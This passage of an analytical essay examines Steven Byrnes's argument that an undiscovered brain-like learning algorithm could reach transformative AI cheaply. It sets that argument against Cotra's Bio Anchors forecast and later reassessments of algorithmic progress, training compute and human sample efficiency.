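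Byrnes also argues more generally that chips are about ten million times faster than neurons, so even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work, the machine would run 100 times faster than a person. This assumes that a chip's clock speed indicates how fast an AI running on it thinks. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives the counterexample of a language model that can produce only about 50 tokens in sequence each second, on GPUs whose clocks tick more than a billion times a second. The same GPUs can serve many users at once, but much of their speed does not make any single train of thought faster.

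### Could copies of one learner share their experience?

If many copies could learn different things at once and then merge, the speed of each copy would matter much less. A commenter on the 2021 post argued that machine learning already works this way. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, trained in hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at a reasonable speed, and GPT-3 learned from batches of millions of tokens. Batches can usefully be larger when the tasks are harder and more varied.

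Byrnes posed this as a thought experiment. Someone makes ten copies of a model comparable to an eight-year-old's brain, and each copy spends an hour on a different activity, such as reading a book about trucks, watching a programme about baking or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. Byrnes asked whether someone could then combine the copies into one model that has learned everything the ten learned, and is no worse than if it had done the ten activities in turn.

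Byrnes thought a machine learning engineer would say that people have been merging what separate copies of a model learn for a long time. He counted that as some evidence that it would work, but his premise is that the brain's algorithm is different from the ones engineers use. He thought a biologist would say that brains did not evolve to merge what they learn and that there is every reason to think it impossible. His own view was in between. He thought copies could probably share what they learned about unrelated subjects if someone merged them often enough, but some learning has to happen in order, since people need multiplication before exponentiation, and both long before advanced algebra.

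The commenter answered that the biologist was begging the question. Animals can't split and merge, so evolution would never have made use of the ability even if their learning algorithms allowed it. Their failure to do it is no evidence about whether the algorithms would allow it. The commenter also found it hard to see how extra experience could hurt, since someone facing a maze full of traps would be glad to watch other people try it first.

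Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would be useful but didn't know whether it could reduce 30 subjective years to 15, five or two. He had used the biologist's answer only as a worst case.

The commenter is right about the animals, but that doesn't show how large the benefit would be. In one of the commenter's examples, an image-recognition network needed 3,000 training steps instead of 117,000 when each step used the whole dataset. With almost unlimited computing power, training would be 39 times faster. But each of those steps involves far more work, so parallel learning can save time while using more computation. Another commenter observed that the brain seems to learn quickly from one experience at a time. If so, averaging over thousands of experiences may help a brain-like learner less than it helps existing networks.

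By 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expected training from scratch to adult level to take "maybe a couple weeks", through some mixture of faster chips, parallel learning and avoiding the time that people waste. He described this as a speedup of more than 100, but shortening 30 years to two weeks requires a speedup of about 800, since a speedup of 100 would still leave almost four months.

He also imagines researchers using about ten H100s. At about 1e15 FLOP/s each, these would perform 1.2e22 FLOP in two weeks, or roughly 1% of a human lifetime's computation. The two-week figure is therefore right only if the inefficiency factor is about 0.01, and there is little evidence for that. His 2021 claim doesn't require a factor nearly that low.

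### Real-world data and repeated runs

Fast hardware wouldn't help if the learner had to spend tens of thousands of hours controlling a robot and talking to people in real time. Ten thousand hours is a little over a year without breaks, and 50,000 is almost six years, so this alone could use up the time Byrnes allows for training. He thinks such a requirement is highly unlikely. He expects videos, books and virtual reality to provide nearly all the experience, with a little real-world practice at the end, and points out that people quickly learn to get around in virtual reality after a lifetime outside it. But those people are moving from a richer environment to a simpler one, and the machine would have to do the opposite.

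The delay also depends on how many full-length runs researchers need. Byrnes suggests as few as one or two, along with many smaller studies. He believes OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once, after choosing its settings from smaller experiments. Researchers could run several experiments at once, and they could probably repair a partly trained model instead of starting again.

GPT-3 is a favourable example, because OpenAI already knew from smaller language models roughly how performance changed with size. A fundamentally different algorithm would have its own scaling laws, which someone would first have to measure. Small studies might also miss problems that appear only after many subjective years. Five consecutive failed runs of 140 days each would take less than two years, but if each run took five years, a single failure would break the ten-year limit.

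### Adding up the delays

Byrnes's estimates of three to six years of engineering and five years of training add up to between eight and 11 years. Ten years is a reasonable reading of these numbers, but it leaves little room for delays.

His probabilities are harder to combine. If engineering has a 50% chance of taking less than five years, and training independently has a 30% chance of adding less than five, the chance of both is 15%. The chance that the total is under ten years is higher, because a quick result in one part can make up for a delay in the other. The two are also likely to be correlated, since an algorithm that is hard to spread across chips would be slow both to develop and to train. More than 25% is a defensible guess, but it doesn't follow from the separate estimates, and it applies only if his four assumptions are true. Someone who gave all four a one-in-three chance of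 being true and accepted 25% for the rest would put the overall probability at about 8%.

These delays limit how late TAI could arrive without saying which route gets there first. If someone discovered the algorithm in 2035 and the remaining work took ten years, TAI would arrive by 2045 at the latest, but another method might produce it in 2038. Since neither the discovery nor the delay is certain, the bound is really on the probability:

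P(TAI by a given year) ≥ P(discovery year + delay ≤ that year)

If there is a 30% chance that the algorithm is discovered by 2035, and an independent 25% chance that the remaining work takes no more than ten years, the probability of TAI by 2045 is at least 7.5%. Other routes to TAI can only raise this probability, unless work on them takes people and money away from this one.

In both *Foom & Doom 1* and the January 2026 revision of *Two subsystems*, Byrnes has since said that he expects brain-like superintelligence in about five to 25 years, though he stresses that nobody knows. If only a couple of those years come after someone discovers the algorithm, nearly all of his uncertainty is about when that discovery will happen.

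## What later reassessments of Bio Anchors mean for the argument

Cotra's dates, unlike Byrnes's, depend on trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, and there are now six years of data to check them against. Her median date was probably far too late, mainly because deep learning improved much faster than she expected.

### The updates of 2022

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median for TAI to about 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was a lower bar for TAI. She had pictured a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can do, above all scientific research, but now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine learning, because AI would then speed up its own development and soon become able to do the rest. She also found that her 2020 estimate of the price of computation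 had been nearly ten times too high, and she gave significant weight to a new "GPT-N" anchor, the computation needed to scale a language model up to roughly the size of a brain.

None of this brought Cotra much closer to Byrnes's view. She no longer thought the first transformative models would need to match people's sample efficiency, but she had seen no good evidence that machine learning could. Some people had pointed to EfficientZero, a program that learned the basic workings of each video game from a couple of hours of play, but she thought a person would need only 15 to 60 seconds to understand what was going on. She said she would be impressed by a model that did well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime.

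Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raised the weight of the lifetime anchor. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he gave it 10% in his best guess and 16% in an aggressive version, compared with Cotra's 5%. He also assumed that a transformative model would run on about a third of the brain's computation, where Cotra had assumed ten times the brain's, and he cut the weights of the evolution and genome anchors from 10% each to 3% and 1%. His best-guess median was 2036, and by December 2023 he had moved to 2030 or earlier. But he was still adjusting a model of how deep learning scales. He gave the lifetime anchor more weight because he expected deep learning to need less computation, so the change is not evidence for an undiscovered algorithm.

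### How fast algorithms improved

In February 2026, Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten compared the forecast with Epoch AI's measurements of effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra had expected about 3.6-fold. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 successor to her model allows for AI speeding up AI research, had also expected about 3.6-fold. Both had been roughly right about spending and the price of chips, but they had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%, a threefold gain.

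Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years for TAI, because researchers can work directly on a benchmark but not on TAI. Even the unadjusted rate is only a 1.7-fold gain per year. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve far faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where most of the gains have already been made, and matching AlexNet was an easy task.

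Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. A reader of Astral Codex Ten noticed that none of her 2022 updates was a straightforward increase in the assumed rate of progress. Hobbhahn did increase it, but even his aggressive version assumed at most a doubling each year.

Alexander took his comparison from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), a review of Davidson's model. Crox reports a wider gap than Alexander does, with growth of about 12-fold a year compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's interactive model. Crox also finds that Davidson badly underestimated the growth of physical computation, so algorithms account for only about half of the shortfall on Crox's figures, measured in orders of magnitude, compared with about three quarters on Alexander's.

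Alexander also says that Epoch AI's numbers move the date in Davidson's model to 2030, but in Crox's review the faster growth only moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% requires six more orders of magnitude of compute. With both changes, the model gives late 2028, and the average over Crox's scenarios is about 2030. He accepts that the true share could be 0.25% or 15%, which would shift the date substantially, so the 2030 date is much less certain than the growth rates.

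The threefold rate is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that better training techniques and data cut the cost of developing models by the same factor each year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* concerns a different quantity, the fall in the cost of matching an existing capability. A commenter there thought 60-fold was too high but threefold too low.

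The benefit of some algorithmic improvements also depends on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed 2.8 million GPU-hours for its final training run, while Meta's Llama 3.1 needed 31 million on more powerful chips. But the techniques that gave DeepSeek the largest gains work best in large models, so they would do less for a training run as small as 1e24 FLOP.

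In Cotra's model, better algorithms could reduce the lifetime anchor's median requirement by only about two orders of magnitude, from 1e28 FLOP in 2020 to 1e26 by 2100. At a threefold gain each year, a reduction of that size would take just over four years. A single discovery that cut the requirement to 1e24 was far outside what she had allowed for. Holden Karnofsky had acknowledged this gap on his blog, Cold Takes, writing that a breakthrough in algorithms, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could bring TAI much sooner for reasons "essentially not modeled in Bio Anchors at all".

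### Why the choice of anchor mattered little

Many early critics of Bio Anchors attacked its strange list of biological quantities. Alexander thinks the list hardly affected the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The anchor he finds most plausible, which assumes a brain-sized model that has to plan over hours or days, is near the average, so using it alone would barely change the median date.

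Fast growth makes the choice of hypothesis matter even less. The medians of Cotra's hypotheses range from 1e28 to 1e41 FLOP. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it crosses that range in 23 years, but at 10.7-fold it takes less than 13. The faster pace may not last, since Crox expects the growth of physical computation to become too expensive around 2030, when the data centres for one new generation of models would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

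Alexander's argument is about the median date, while the lifetime anchor mainly affected Cotra's probabilities for the early years. He may be right that the anchors cancel out, but that doesn't show that 5% was the right weight for the lifetime anchor.

Alexander also revisits an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who criticised Bio Anchors when it came out. Yudkowsky reasoned that if deep learning would take until the 2050s to produce TAI, people would probably find a better paradigm before then. TAI would therefore come sooner than Cotra thought, either because deep learning progressed quickly or because something replaced it. Alexander judges that deep learning did progress quickly, and that no new paradigm had appeared by early 2026.

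Byrnes's argument describes in detail how a new paradigm could bring TAI sooner. This would have mattered a great deal if Cotra's dates had been right. Her median was 2050, so if someone had discovered the brain's algorithm in 2030 and developing it had taken ten years, TAI would have arrived a decade earlier than through deep learning. If deep learning is on course to produce TAI around 2030, someone would have to discover that algorithm almost immediately to change the date. Byrnes's conditional claim could still be true, but it now changes a forecast much less unless deep learning stalls.

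### Actual training runs compared with the anchor

Cotra's anchors are measured in FLOP used with 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison has to adjust the physical FLOP of later training runs for better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the adjustment after six years is to multiply physical FLOP by about 730.

Crox estimates that training GPT-4 took about 3e25 physical FLOP. If the largest training runs have grown between 3.6-fold and fivefold a year since its release in 2023, the largest run of 2026 would use between 1e27 and 4e27 FLOP. That would be more than 1,000 times what a brain performs in a lifetime and about the same as Cotra's 1e27, even before adjusting for better algorithms. The table converts the training runs to 2020 algorithms and compares them with her anchors. The figure for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is especially rough because Crox inferred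 the model's size from its price.

| Training run or anchor | FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1e23 |
| A brain's lifetime computation, with no inefficiency factor | 1e24 |
| GPT-4 (with 2022 algorithms) | 3e26 |
| Lifetime anchor, with Cotra's factor of 1,000 | 1e27 |
| Lifetime anchor after truncation | 1e28 |
| o1 (2024) | 1e28 |
| Largest run of 2026, projected | 1e30 to 3e30 |
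| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 |

The projected run is closest to the median of the short-horizon neural network anchor, which training runs will pass within about a year at the current rate of growth. Training runs passed the lifetime anchor's median around the end of 2024.

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and in 2026 AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But AI has not yet made the world economy grow ten times faster, which was Cotra's test for transformative AI.

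This counts against the lifetime anchor as Cotra understood it, but only moderately, because her distribution was so wide. If it was roughly normal, about 60% of the probability left after truncation lies below 1e30 FLOP. A hypothesis that implied a 60% chance of something that hasn't happened should lose about 60% of its weight relative to one that implied almost no chance of it. The loss should be somewhat smaller here, because a transformative model could exist for a while before it affected economic statistics.

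Cotra's argument about missing buyers is also stronger now that companies have spent the sums she had in mind on single models. Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train, and the model was not transformative.

A threefold gain in training efficiency each year for six years also nearly cancels Cotra's inefficiency factor of 1,000. If the gains applied equally at every scale, a model trained on 1.4e24 FLOP in 2026 would be as good as one trained on 1e27 FLOP in 2020. GPT-4 was trained on 20 times as much physical computation as that 2026 model and was not transformative AI. So either 1e27 FLOP was too low an estimate of what deep learning would need, or much of the measured progress helps only large models.

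These reassessments barely affect Byrnes's claim. He says that 1e24 FLOP or less would be enough for an algorithm nobody has found. None of the runs in the table used it, so he would expect them not to produce TAI at 1e24 FLOP. The hardware overhang he described is also larger than it was in 2021, since a company that found the algorithm tomorrow could train it with a small fraction of the computation it already uses to train a language model. But his assumption that no unrelated line of research will reach TAI first has become harder to believe with each year of progress in deep learning.

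### Are language models the wrong kind of algorithm?

Byrnes still thinks the brain runs a fundamentally different kind of algorithm from today's AI. In 2021, his example was probabilistic program inference. In the *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he describes the brain's algorithm as a "yet-to-be-invented variation on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning", in which a learner builds a model of the world and uses it to plan how to get reward. The algorithm would also keep learning for as long as it ran.

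He says that language models are not AGI, and that people who are impressed by exam scores overlook how much is missing. His test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue over several years, without any human help. He thinks language models fall "wildly, comically short" of this, because people still have to assign the tasks and keep the project on course.

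His explanation, set out at length in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), is that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, which limits how much they can figure out beyond what people already know. Human societies invented language, science and a world economy from nothing, and he doesn't think billions of language models could do the same, even over thousands of years.

Adam Marblestone, the neuroscientist who wrote Asterisk's essay on Byrnes's theory, agrees with him that AI researchers can learn something from the brain, but disagrees about what. Marblestone thinks they have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but lack the brain's rich set of training signals. If he is right, the missing piece might be something to add to deep learning, and Byrnes would have a weaker reason for ignoring Cotra's scaling formula. Better signals could still let a network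 learn from much less data, but someone would have to show that they do. Marblestone expects that testing the theory properly would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years it measured as over the two years before. The change came in 2024, around when companies started putting more effort into reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Alexander considers this a real change in the pace of deep learning, but too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind.

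This is awkward for Byrnes because a model that earns reward for correct answers is no longer only imitating people. It is also hard to say that a model stays within what people already know when it solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Byrnes can fairly reply that mathematics has clear problems and checkable proofs, while running a company for years has neither. But he would then be defending a narrower claim about long, open-ended projects.

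### Do people really learn from less data?

The best evidence for a different algorithm is still that people seem to need so little experience, but how little depends on what counts as data. In the comments on Cotra's update, one person estimated that someone takes in about 1e15 bits through the senses by the age of 30, but only about 1e10 bits of language. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens contain at most about 6e12 bits. By these estimates, a person has had about 170 times as much data as GPT-3 if all sensory input counts, or about 600 times less if only language does.

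The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen thinks the smaller count is closer to the truth. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he argues that most sensory input is repetitive, and that people who are blind or deaf often have normal fluid intelligence, which would be impossible if the quantity of input mattered so much. He also doubts that choosing what to learn from explains why children learn efficiently, since they will happily watch the same video hundreds of times.

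But Gwern is just as sceptical that the brain has a superior algorithm. Researchers have proposed biologically plausible learning rules since 1949, and none has clearly beaten backpropagation. The human brain also looks much like a scaled-up version of other primates' brains. When researchers compare people or animals with neural networks on equal terms, the networks often learn about as efficiently. For these comparisons, they have trained networks on child-sized datasets, altered video games so that people's prior knowledge doesn't help, and tested vision models alongside chicks raised in virtual reality.

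His example of a language model that learns an unknown language from one grammar book is a weaker test than the chicks, because the model has already read a large part of the internet. In the chick comparison, both learners start with almost no experience, although a chick's visual skills are far from adult human reasoning.

Byrnes and Jeff Hawkins both argue that the cortex learns from scratch, while evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think it contains specialised innate machinery. If Pinker is right, Cotra's point about what evolution gives babies is stronger.

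Like Carl Shulman, Gwern thinks the brain's great size may explain its efficiency. He suggests that a network that large generalises well from small, varied datasets if it learns in very large steps. He rates this as unlikely, but researchers could test it by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps. If the idea is right, ordinary deep learning might reach human-like efficiency with something like a lifetime's computation, in which case the lifetime anchor would be roughly correct without any secret sauce.

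Cotra expects AI to eventually learn new skills much more efficiently, possibly because someone writes a better learning algorithm directly. But in 2022 she thought this would probably happen only after inefficiently trained coding models had greatly accelerated AI research. In that case, Byrnes could be right about the brain and the limits of language models, but researchers would find the algorithm with the help of AI that was already transformative. The lifetime anchor would then help predict how much compute later systems need, but have little bearing on when transformative AI arrived.
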